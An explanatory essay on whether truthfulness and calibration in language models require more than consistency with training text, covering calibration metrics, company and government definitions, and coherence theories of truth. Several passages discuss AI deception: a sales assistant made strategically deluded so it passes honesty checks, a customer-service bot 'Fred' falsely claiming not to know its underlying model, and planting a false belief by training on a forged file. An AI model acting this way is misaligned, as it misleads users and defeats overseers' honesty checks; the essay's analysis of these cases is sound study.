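# Truthfulness and calibration in AI systems: whether they require more than consistency with training

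## What a language model is trained to do, and four standards for judging what it says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and the chatbots that people consult about medicine, law or homework run on such models. People who rely on the answers have reason to care whether these systems are truthful and calibrated. A truthful system states what is true and avoids falsehood, judged against the facts rather than what the system itself treats as true. A calibrated system attaches the right amount of confidence to its claims, so 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are true. Models learn from text that people wrote, which includes many false statements, so truthfulness and calibration may require more than reproducing that text faithfully or avoiding self-contradiction.

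### Next-token prediction and post-training

Training begins with a large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (short words or pieces of words). The model receives the start of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Most stomach ulcers come from", it might give "stress" a probability of 0.5 and "acid" 0.3, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually followed would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this step across the whole collection.

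The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty called log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) write the loss for a whole passage as the sum of its tokens' penalties. Suppose a certain sentence continues with "stress" in 90 of its 100 appearances in the collection. The average penalty on that sentence is then lowest when the model gives "stress" a probability of exactly 0.9, whatever the facts about stomachs are.

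The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows requests poorly. Developers then train it further, a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect instructions paired with good replies and run the same next-token training on those pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare candidate replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the language model towards replies with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second model. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model when a program confirms its final answer, for instance because a sum matches the answer key or code passes its tests.

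These steps change what the model learns to produce. Fine-tuning on example replies still trains it to imitate text. Training on human ratings rewards whatever the raters approve of, even when they are mistaken. Rewarding correct answers ties training most closely to the facts, but it only works for questions that have an answer key, and the people who wrote the key can also be wrong.

### Four standards, and one claim about ulcers

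A statement from such a model can meet or fail four different standards, and checking each of them takes different materials.

| Standard | What a checker compares | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with training text | The probability the model gives a statement, and the probability the statement has in the text the model learned from | The training text |
| Internal consistency | The model's answers and probabilities with one another | The model alone |
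| Agreement with the model's own belief (honesty) | The statement, and what the model treats as true across questions, challenges and uses | The model alone, under many kinds of questioning |
| Agreement with the facts | The statement and the world | Evidence from outside the model |

"Belief" here is a label for a stable pattern of behaviour and carries no claim about an inner life.

Imagine a model that has read only medical text from before 1980. A user asks what causes most stomach ulcers, and the model answers, with 95% confidence, that stress and acid do.

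The answer agrees with the training text. When the Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded the medicine prize to Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, it recalled that stress and lifestyle were still considered the major causes of ulcers in 1982. A careful reader of the old literature would have been almost certain of this, and 95% is a plausible level of confidence because a few earlier doctors had reported ulcers that healed under penicillin.

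The answer can also be completely consistent. The model gives a probability of at most 5% that an infection causes most ulcers, and when asked how to treat a patient, it recommends antacids and rest but not antibiotics. Rewording the question doesn't change its answers. This behaviour is also the evidence that the answer is honest. The model relies on the stress-and-acid account when it gives advice, keeps to it when a user objects, and isn't holding back a better answer.

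The answer is wrong. Marshall and Warren discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1982, and the Nobel Assembly says it causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers (those just below the stomach) and up to 80% of stomach ulcers. The shares vary with time and place, and common painkillers such as ibuprofen (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs) cause many of the other cases. *Meta-Analysis*, which pooled 92 studies with 60,816 patients in 2026, found that only 13.0% of ulcer cases involved neither the bacterium nor those drugs, so stress is unlikely to be the cause of most ulcers.

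The model's claim is false in the sense most doctors before 1980 would have meant it, which is that everyday stress and excess acid, without infection, account for most cases. Acid does contribute to the damage once the stomach lining's defences fail, and *Trends in incidence, prevalence, and mortality of peptic ulcer disease in Asia* lists extensive burns, head injuries and major surgery among the physical stresses that can bring on an ulcer. Everyday stress does not cause ulcers, according to Mayo Clinic's *Peptic ulcer* (2024), though it can make the symptoms worse.

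The answer was false in 1979 too, but an examiner that year would have marked it correct, because the answer key came from the same books as the model's training text. Answers that agree with a key usually agree with the facts as well, though this one did not.

The 95% figure also changes meaning between training and use. During training, a probability is a forecast of how often authors continue a sentence in a given way. In the reply to the user, it is an estimate of how likely a claim about stomachs is to be true. The forecast can serve as that estimate only to the extent that authors' statements match the facts.

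In other cases, a reply meets a different set of standards. Suppose a developer post-trains the same old model to reply "a bacterium" to this one question and changes nothing else. The reply is now true, but it departs from the medical text, contradicts the model's advice on treatment, and misreports what the model treats as true everywhere else. If a model with current medical knowledge gives in to a user who insists the answer is stress, its reply is both false and dishonest. Honesty is harder to separate from consistency, because a model whose answer changes with every rewording has no belief, in the sense used here, for its statements to report faithfully or unfaithfully.

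### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

One false claim at 95% confidence does not show that a model is badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of groups of claims. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, give the standard definition for any predictor of a yes-or-no outcome. Let Y equal 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, and let c be the confidence attached to it. The system is calibrated if, for every level p that it uses,

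P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p.

A system is calibrated if, among the claims it makes with confidence p, the share that are true is p. Suppose the old medical model gives 95% confidence to a hundred claims. If 95 of them are true by today's evidence, the model is calibrated at that level, even though the ulcer claim is one of the five false ones. If only 70 are true, it is overconfident by 25 points. A calibrated system can therefore state falsehoods, as long as it does so at the rate its confidence implies.

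Counting how many of the hundred hold up requires current medical knowledge, which the model cannot access. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for self-consistency, includes calibration among its case studies but notes that, unlike the other examples, this check needs an external source of ground truth because the model cannot compute the correctness of its answers by itself. The concession matters because an internal check would have better supported the paper's case.

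In an invented example of the measurement, a model answers twenty questions and gives a confidence level with each answer. A checker marks the answers against a key and groups them by confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all answers | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 20 points | 0.40 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25 points | 0.20 | 5 |
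| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 13 points | 0.15 | 2 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The group at 60% sits on the diagonal. The groups at 95% and 75% fall below it, which means the model was overconfident. The group at 20% lies above it, which means the model was right more often than its confidence implied.

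Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. For each group, the checker takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, multiplies it by the group's share of all answers, and adds up the results. Here the sum is 8 + 5 + 0 + 2, or 15 points, usually written as 0.15. Because the gaps are absolute, underconfidence in one group does not cancel overconfidence in another. If it did, the total would be 11 points, the difference between average confidence over all twenty answers (71%) and accuracy (60%).

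ECE is the most common calibration measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but it has known weaknesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the result depends on how the checker groups the answers, a choice that researchers rarely justify. If the checker sorts the twenty answers into only two groups, confidence of 80% and above and confidence below 80%, the ECE is 0.11, because the cautious answers now offset some of the overconfident ones. Small groups also add noise, since three answers can never be 20% correct.

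A low ECE also does not guarantee that a model's probabilities are useful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a predictor which always reports the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint of which answers to trust. In the example, a model that attached 60% to all twenty answers would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. This score also depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

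### Where the confidence figure comes from

The calculation requires a confidence for every answer, which usually comes from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, or the confidence stated in the model's output.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model gives the letter "B" is its confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and usually correct for length, since every extra token lowers the product. But the same answer can be worded as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and a model that divides its probability among these wordings can appear less confident in that answer than it is.

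Repeated sampling avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and those were typically overconfident. Letting models reason step by step could also worsen calibration, sometimes by making them underconfident. On school mathematics, the most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality.

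The kind of post-training seems to matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated, while the one that had also undergone DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Results from one model family aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the change of training target hurts calibration more than training on instructions does.

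Users see the confidence a model states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and this is often the only signal available for a commercial model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Some methods combine stated confidence with the model's token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that stops the model after the "0." of a confidence figure and reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. If "8" has probability 0.6 and "6" has 0.4, the method takes the middle of each digit's range, 0.85 and 0.65, and weights them by those probabilities to get 0.77.

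These sources can give different confidence levels for the same answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites work in which the confidence that models stated after RLHF was more reliable than their underlying probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that such comparisons are fragile. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 settings, this change alone reversed which source had the lower ECE. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the confidence came from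 and how the researchers measured it.

For the old medical model, all three sources could agree. The tokens for "stress and acid" could have a probability of 0.95, 95 of 100 sampled answers could give that cause, and the model could state its confidence as 95%. These are all measurements of the model, not of patients. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that agreement among sampled answers does not guarantee that they are correct. The model's answer about ulcers agrees with its training text, its other answers and its own belief, but it is false. Which of the four standards do truthfulness and calibration require?

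## How researchers, developers and governments define truthfulness and calibration

Published definitions differ on whether a truthful system has to be right. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) judges a system's statements by whether they are true, whatever the system believes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. It defines a truthful model as one that sincerely asserts only what it believes, which matches honesty among the four standards. The old medical model that blames ulcers on stress is therefore truthful by Anthropic's definition but not by the one in *Truthful AI*.

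OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Executive Order 14319 also matter because of who must follow them. The *Model Spec* sets out the intended behaviour of the models behind ChatGPT. The executive order, published in the Federal Register (2025), tells United States agencies to buy only language models that developers have built to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

| Source | What the system must do | Standard |
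|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Avoid stating falsehoods, and above all those it could have recognised | Agreement with the facts, as far as the available evidence reveals them |
| Anthropic | Sincerely assert only what it believes, with confidence that fits the evidence | Honesty, with a separate demand about evidence |
| OpenAI | Not lie or mislead, and answer factual questions from evidence and reliable sources | Honesty, with reliable sources standing in for the facts |
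| Executive Order 14319 | Be truthful when a user seeks factual information or analysis | Agreement with the facts, with no test for it |

None of these definitions treats agreement with training text or freedom from contradiction as sufficient. Evans and colleagues give a reason why agreement with training text is not enough. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, repeated common misconceptions from its training text, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

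The company documents describe targets. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules. A good score on such tests would show that a model follows the company's definitions, but those definitions could still be poor.

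### Why judge statements and not beliefs?

Besides truthfulness and honesty, Evans and colleagues define a third property, calling a system "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. They considered making honesty the main requirement but decided against it.

One problem with judging whether an AI system is honest is that someone has to work out what it believes before calling it dishonest. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one whose workings nobody could interpret. Training could also produce such a system unintentionally, if systems earned more reward when their beliefs were hard to read.

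Another problem is that a large system may have no single set of beliefs. Evans and colleagues compare it to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, even though the spokesperson hasn't. Similarly, a future product that combines dozens of models could output a falsehood without any model contradicting its own beliefs. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built the product would still be responsible if the product as a whole could have avoided the error.

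Their remaining argument is about what they call strategic delusion. Suppose a developer trains a sales assistant with two rewards, one for selling a food supplement and one for saying only what it believes. The assistant can earn both by coming to believe that the supplement works. A developer could also induce this belief deliberately. In either case, the assistant would pass an honesty check.

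Better tools for reading a model's internal states would weaken the first of these arguments, but strategic delusion would remain a problem even with a perfect lie detector, because the deluded assistant isn't lying. Strategic delusion seems to me the best reason not to rely on honesty alone.

Evans and colleagues concede that honesty has one advantage, because a developer may be able to build a completely honest system, whereas nobody can build one that says a great deal and is never wrong. They therefore keep honesty checks as one part of a wider standard. Anthropic's constitution narrows the gap between honesty and accuracy by also requiring confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning. The deluded sales assistant would therefore break the constitution's rule on calibration even though it passed the rule on truthfulness.

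### Negligent falsehoods

A rule against all false statements would be unworkable, because neither the people enforcing it nor the AI system can always identify them. Evans and colleagues instead target "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood varies with the setting, so legal advice might face a stricter limit than film recommendations. Their proposal would penalise only negligent cases, where the system could feasibly have recognised the problem. An assessor would consider what information the system had, how well the AI of the day could understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in the field, but not why the system made the statement.

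By this test, the medical model trained only on pre-1980 text isn't negligent when it says stress causes most ulcers, because all its training text supported the claim. A present-day chatbot that gave the same answer would be negligent. A system can therefore comply with the rule and still make some false claims.

This standard differs from agreement with training text when the text contains good evidence for a minority view. Suppose 90 articles in a training collection repeat the stress theory and 10 report careful studies that point to a bacterium. A model that matches its training text assigns most of the probability to the stress theory. That answer is negligent if AI systems of the day can distinguish a careful study from a repeated assumption.

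The condition about the AI of the day is also weak. If all companies sold models that merely echoed the majority, an assessor might conclude that no system could have done better and excuse every developer. Evans and colleagues expect minimum standards to rise over time, but that helps only if someone keeps building better systems for comparison.

Their standard also counts a system that states nothing as perfectly truthful, so they want developers to make systems informative as well. For statements that are true but misleading, they suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. A truthful system would have to answer correctly or decline to answer. OpenAI more directly requires that, by default, its models not withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth.

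### Tarot cards, satire and a bot named Fred

Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones and applies its honesty rules only to sincere ones. A sincere assertion is the model's own claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that the model and the user both understand is not a direct expression of the model's views, such as a line in a persuasive essay that the user requested.

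Anthropic's example of answering within a framework is tarot. If a user asks what a card means, Claude can explain its meaning in tarot practice without discussing whether the cards predict anything. The user can still ask whether tarot works, and Claude's answer to that is a sincere assertion. Similarly, "stress and acid" correctly answers the question of what doctors in 1979 thought caused ulcers. Answering this way depends on a shared understanding that the answer is given within the framework, and the model has to guess whether the user has that understanding. A user who asks which herb a traditional healer would give for an ulcer may be curious about the tradition, or may be in pain and planning to take the herb.

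OpenAI similarly allows the model to supply invented government statistics to a user who wants them for a satirical article, because the user cannot reasonably expect them to be true.

OpenAI's guidance on developer instructions is harder to reconcile with honesty. In one of its examples, a company has built a customer-service bot named Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and instructs it to hide this. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, OpenAI counts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as correct. That reply is a false statement about what the bot knows, and it isn't performative in Anthropic's sense, because the user hasn't agreed to any pretence.

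OpenAI permits it because the rule against lying is a default that explicit instructions can override, although the company warns developers that misleading people may violate its usage policies. When honesty would mean revealing explicitly confidential information, OpenAI prefers that the model refuse or omit the information, but it ranks even an outright lie above disclosure. A user who reads "do not lie" in the Model Spec could easily miss these exceptions.

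### What the definitions require of confidence

In statistics, calibration is a property of groups of claims, but Anthropic uses the word for something closer to good judgment about each claim. Anthropic says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

A model can satisfy one sense without the other. The old medical model may have weighed the evidence available in 1979 correctly and still be overconfident when its answers are checked against what is known today. A model that attaches its overall success rate to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't reflect the evidence for each claim. Anthropic's rule describes how a model should form its confidence, and testing whether the rule worked requires comparing that confidence with how often the model's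 answers are correct.

Evans and colleagues place good calibration within "broad truthfulness", an ideal that also includes clarity and not misleading people with true statements. They consider this ideal too vague to enforce as a whole, but their narrower rule includes part of it. Under that rule, a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if the system presents it with much more confidence than it deserves.

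OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This matters more as the stakes rise and the model becomes less certain. By default, the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages. This makes conversation more natural but calibration harder to measure, because an evaluator must first decide what probability "I think" conveys.

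OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Whether this ranking encourages calibrated behaviour depends on the distances between the steps, which OpenAI doesn't give. Suppose, for illustration, that the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and let p be the model's probability of being right. The expected scores are then:

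- Confident answer: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- Hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- No answer: 0

When p is above 0.5, a confident answer has the highest expected score, and when p is below 0.5, silence does, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points rather than 2, the expected score for a confident answer becomes 6p − 4. The model then scores best by staying silent below 0.5, hedging between 0.5 and 0.75, and answering confidently above 0.75. The same ranking can therefore reward bluffing or caution depending on the penalties, so a developer who turned it into a training reward would have to choose them carefully.

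The federal order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This wording covers gaps in public knowledge but largely leaves out gaps in the model's own knowledge. When a model misremembers a date that every encyclopedia gives correctly, the reliable information is complete and consistent, but the model should still be unsure. OpenAI's guidance covers both kinds of gap.

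### Who decides what is true

People have to judge whether an AI system meets a standard that refers to the facts, and Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to do this. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a system was robustly truthful, including before its release. Technology companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could create them by law.

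One objection is that a sixteenth-century society with the same institutions would have certified leeches as a cure. Its adjudicators would have consulted the best physicians available, and a system that denied that leeches work would have seemed negligent. Evans and colleagues accept that every mechanism makes errors and that a fixed arbiter could entrench the beliefs of its time. They reply that the rules should target only egregious untruths, that systems should be free to propose alternative theories, and that adjudicators should not be strongly bound by precedent.

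In the leech example, these safeguards would probably have let a system describe a theory on which bloodletting does nothing and suggest how to test it, but not flatly assert the truth. This is only a partial answer, but the fair comparison is with the same society without the scheme, where patients were already getting leeches. Certification makes things worse to the extent that it spreads one mistaken view to millions of users at once or discourages people from looking for a better one.

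Political capture is a different danger, because the adjudicators may know the truth and rule against it. Evans and colleagues warn that a government or party could use the adjudication system for censorship or propaganda, and that early standards might persist for decades. Their safeguards are goals for people who want a fair system, so they offer little protection against a government that doesn't want one.

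The American order sets a truth standard as part of a political programme. President Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, under the title "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from inaccurate outputs driven by ideologies like diversity, equity and inclusion. The truth-seeking clause itself is worded neutrally and mentions no ideology.

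The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum dated December 11, sets out the details of enforcement. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply documentation and a channel for complaints about outputs. Agencies that want more assurance can request bias tests, benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy, and an account of any training that affects factuality. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

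The Department of Energy (2026) was passing these requirements on to its procurement staff in May 2026. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

The buying agency decides whether an output violates the principles. The memorandum provides no independent judge and no method for settling a factual dispute, so an agency could treat a true statement it dislikes as ideology. But the memorandum's reach is limited, since it doesn't regulate private use of AI, exempts national security systems, and mostly has agencies request information from vendors. The fact sheet is evidence of the administration's motive, which is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that any agency has rejected a true answer.

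The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and requires their providers to declare that level and how they measured it. Because this requirement concerns the rate of correct results, an individual error doesn't necessarily breach it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, applies to individual claims. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected. These requirements don't amount to a general rule that chatbots must tell the truth, nor do they require a chatbot to express calibrated confidence in ordinary conversation.

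### When a health agency is probably wrong

Imagine that chatbots had existed in the late 1980s. One of them was trained on the old textbooks and the new studies of *Helicobacter pylori*, and it gives an 80% probability to the claim that infection causes most ulcers. The national health agency's leaflet still says that stress and acid cause them. A patient asks the chatbot what causes ulcers.

Anthropic gives the clearest instruction for this case. The model should report that the infection theory is probably right, explain its uncertainty, and not defer to the leaflet merely because it is official. However, a mistaken model could just as sincerely contradict an agency that is right. One check is whether the model's confidence is calibrated. If it disagrees with official bodies on a hundred claims at 80% confidence, it should eventually prove right on about 80 of them. If it is right on only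 40, patients would have been better off with the leaflets. This check can take a long time, since disputes may take decades to settle. Marshall and Warren received their prize 23 years after their discovery.

OpenAI's rule gives conflicting guidance here. Its models should use reliable sources, which would normally include the health agency, and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, which here means the new studies. On topics with several perspectives, they should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but in this case the stress theory is more widely accepted while the infection theory has stronger evidence. The most likely result is a reply that describes both views, though the rule doesn't determine which should come first.

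OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update, dated August 18, 2026, that clarifies its guidance on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update would matter if the patient asked how to relax in order to cure an ulcer.

Under the scheme in *Truthful AI*, the reply "infection causes most ulcers" is true, but adjudicators who trusted the agency might class it as a suspected falsehood. The chatbot could avoid the penalty by saying that recent studies point to an infection and that the agency disagrees, which is true whichever side is right. That reply would also fit the federal wording better, because the reliable information is contradictory. It would be awkward if the health agency itself bought the chatbot, because the agency that wrote the mistaken leaflet would then judge whether the chatbot was seeking the truth.

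### When there is no agreed answer

A question like "Should euthanasia be legal?" is difficult in a different way, because there may be no fact to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues use a minimal notion of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and leave deeper theories to philosophers. This doesn't settle whether a moral claim can be true. In practice, a system wouldn't have to take a side, because they want to leave room for reasonable disagreement and the system could stay silent. The standard would still apply to factual claims, such as which countries permit euthanasia.

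Anthropic's definition of truthfulness is easier to apply here, since it only requires that Claude not profess a view it doesn't hold. Claude can decline to give an opinion and still meet that requirement. But two models could sincerely state opposite views on euthanasia and both count as truthful, so the definition gives a user no reason to prefer either.

OpenAI uses this question as an example. It says the model should generally present the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. OpenAI therefore decides which moral questions count as open, and it acknowledges that neutrality on those questions may itself be controversial. Developers can also override the default of neutrality. For instance, a developer can instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and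 OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction.

The federal order has a similar exception. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. The hidden instruction that OpenAI tolerates could therefore cause problems under a government contract.

When there is no answer key, a checker has to compare the model's answers with one another. The Office of Management and Budget mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request an argument for legal euthanasia and another against it, then compare their length, their tone and how fully each one meets the request. This tests internal consistency, so it can reveal a model that argues for one side and refuses to argue for the other, but not a model that supports both sides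 equally well with invented statistics.

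## Philosophical arguments on whether consistency can amount to truth

Comparing a model's answers with one another can expose a contradiction, but it doesn't seem able to show that the answers are true. Some philosophers, however, have held that a statement is true because it fits with a suitable body of beliefs. If they are right, developers might be able to make a model truthful by making it thoroughly consistent.

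### Four theories of truth

The correspondence theory is the closest to everyday thinking. It holds that a statement is true if it matches the way things are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, what makes a statement true on this view is usually some objective feature of the world. A language model's statement about ulcers would be true or false because of what happens in stomachs.

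On the coherence theory, a statement is true if and only if it coheres with a specified set of statements. Some early supporters took "coheres with" to mean "is consistent with", but that condition is too weak. Nobody knows how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on November 17, 1807. "She wrote ten" and "she wrote eleven" are each consistent with everything else people believe about her, yet they can't both be true. More plausible versions require that the set entail the statement, or that the statement and the set help to explain each other.

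Supporters also disagree about which set of beliefs a claim must cohere with to be true. It could be the largest consistent set of things that people now believe, what people would believe at the end of all inquiry, or the beliefs of an all-knowing being. None of these is the set of one model's outputs, so even a coherence theorist needn't call a model truthful just because its answers agree with one another. If truth depends on what people believe at the time, the ulcer claim may have been true in 1979 and become false later, but if it depends on what they would believe at the end of inquiry, the claim was presumably false all along.

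Pragmatists hold that a proposition is true if it is useful to believe, according to the textbook account summarised in *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth*. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Lopez-Paz (2026) quotes at length in *Against All Likelihood*, had a wider kind of usefulness in mind. He argued that false beliefs may work in one situation, but their success isn't robust. For example, the theory that stress and acid cause ulcers led doctors to prescribe antacids, which relieve pain, but a doctor who relied on it would never have prescribed the antibiotics that clear the infection. A pragmatist would therefore judge a chatbot's statement by how well people fare when they act on it in many different situations, not only by whether it comforts them.

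Deflationists think that to call a statement true is just to assert it, and that truth has no deeper nature beyond the minimal notion in *Truthful AI*. Ramsey, in *The coherence theory of truth*, held that the truth of a belief that A is B depends on whether A is B, not on whether the belief belongs to a coherent system. On this view, as on the correspondence theory, an examiner has to find out what causes ulcers to tell whether a model's statement about their cause is true.

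### The case for coherence

The argument for coherence starts from how people check their beliefs. A doctor who doubts the stress theory can look through an endoscope, read a laboratory report or ask a colleague. Each gives her another belief, such as that the sample contained bacteria, and she compares the stress theory with that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Donald Davidson complained that nobody had explained how an experience could justify a belief. Carl Hempel and Otto Neurath argued in the 1930s that people can't get outside their beliefs to compare a statement with the bare facts, so they can only know that it fits their other beliefs.

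That conclusion is about knowledge and doesn't settle what truth is. A statement could match the facts even if nobody could confirm the match. To close this gap, a more recent version of the argument turns to meaning:

1. The conditions that make a sentence true are the conditions in which speakers make a practice of asserting it.
2. Speakers can only make a practice of asserting it in conditions that they recognise as justifying it.
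3. The only such conditions they can recognise are those in which the sentence fits their beliefs.
4. A sentence is therefore true when it fits those beliefs.

A critic can reject the third step. People who say "it's snowing" when snow falls are responding to the snow, even if they do so through a belief.

Brand Blanshard argued that truth must consist in coherence because people use coherence to test for truth. If truth were instead a match with reality, he said, coherence would not be a test of it, since a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might match nothing in reality. Nicholas Rescher objected that a test can be good without being infallible. Fever, for instance, is a useful sign of infection, but infection doesn't consist in having a fever.

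A base language model learns from text and can only compare text with more text, so it may look like a mind that can't get outside its beliefs. But the people who judge the model can compare its statements with biopsies and drug trials. Even if those results reach them as beliefs, the model didn't supply them, so the comparison tests more than the model's own consistency.

The coherence theory is more plausible for subjects where there may be no facts to match. W. V. Quine thought scientists could test their claims against nature, whereas people could judge moral claims only by their own moral standards. He concluded that "a coherence theory is evidently the lot of ethics". On this view, the opinion that euthanasia should be legal could be true only by fitting a system of moral beliefs, and someone would still have to say whose system counts.

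### Bishop Stubbs and the forged file

Bertrand Russell's best-known argument against the coherence theory uses William Stubbs, a Victorian bishop and historian whom nobody hanged. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, it has become known as the "Bishop Stubbs objection". It runs as follows:

1. Take a statement that everyone knows to be false, such as "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder".
2. Write other statements that support it, such as a coroner's report, the testimony of two witnesses, a judge's sentence and an explanation of why the history books omit the affair.
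3. These statements support one another, so the false statement coheres with the set.
4. The statement that Stubbs died a natural death coheres with a different set. A coherence theorist who prefers this set because it matches the facts has adopted the correspondence theory.

A coherence theorist might choose the larger or simpler set, but two rival sets could be equally large and simple. Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* describes a bolder answer from idealists such as Harold Joachim, who held that any set of statements short of the whole truth contradicts itself somewhere. If so, logic alone would be enough to reject the forged file on Stubbs. This is hard to accept, since a careful novelist can describe a murder trial without contradiction.

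The more common reply is that truth means fitting with statements that people believe, and nobody believes the file on Stubbs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this as an answer to Russell. Ralph Walker then asked what makes it true that people believe one set and not another. If it is the fact that they believe it, then at least one truth depends on a fact. If it is again fit with believed statements, the same question arises about those. Coherence theorists reply that the fact that people believe something need not be what makes the statement about their belief true. They add that the correspondence theory leads to a similar regress, because the statement "this sentence matches the facts" must itself match the facts.

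Language models make it harder to reply that nobody believes the file. A developer could have one model write such a file in minutes, then try to train a second model on it until the second treated the hanging as a fact in all its answers. If belief is just a stable pattern of behaviour, the second model would then believe the file. A coherence theorist could reasonably insist that only human beliefs count, but then the model's own consistency would play no part in making its statements true.

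### Can a coherent system lose touch with the world?

Most modern coherence theorists make the more modest claim that coherence justifies people in holding their beliefs, and many also consider it a sign of truth. They either accept that truth is a match with the facts or leave its nature open, so someone who rejects the coherence theory of truth can still hold this view. It is also more relevant than that theory to anyone who wants to use a model's consistency as evidence that its answers are right.

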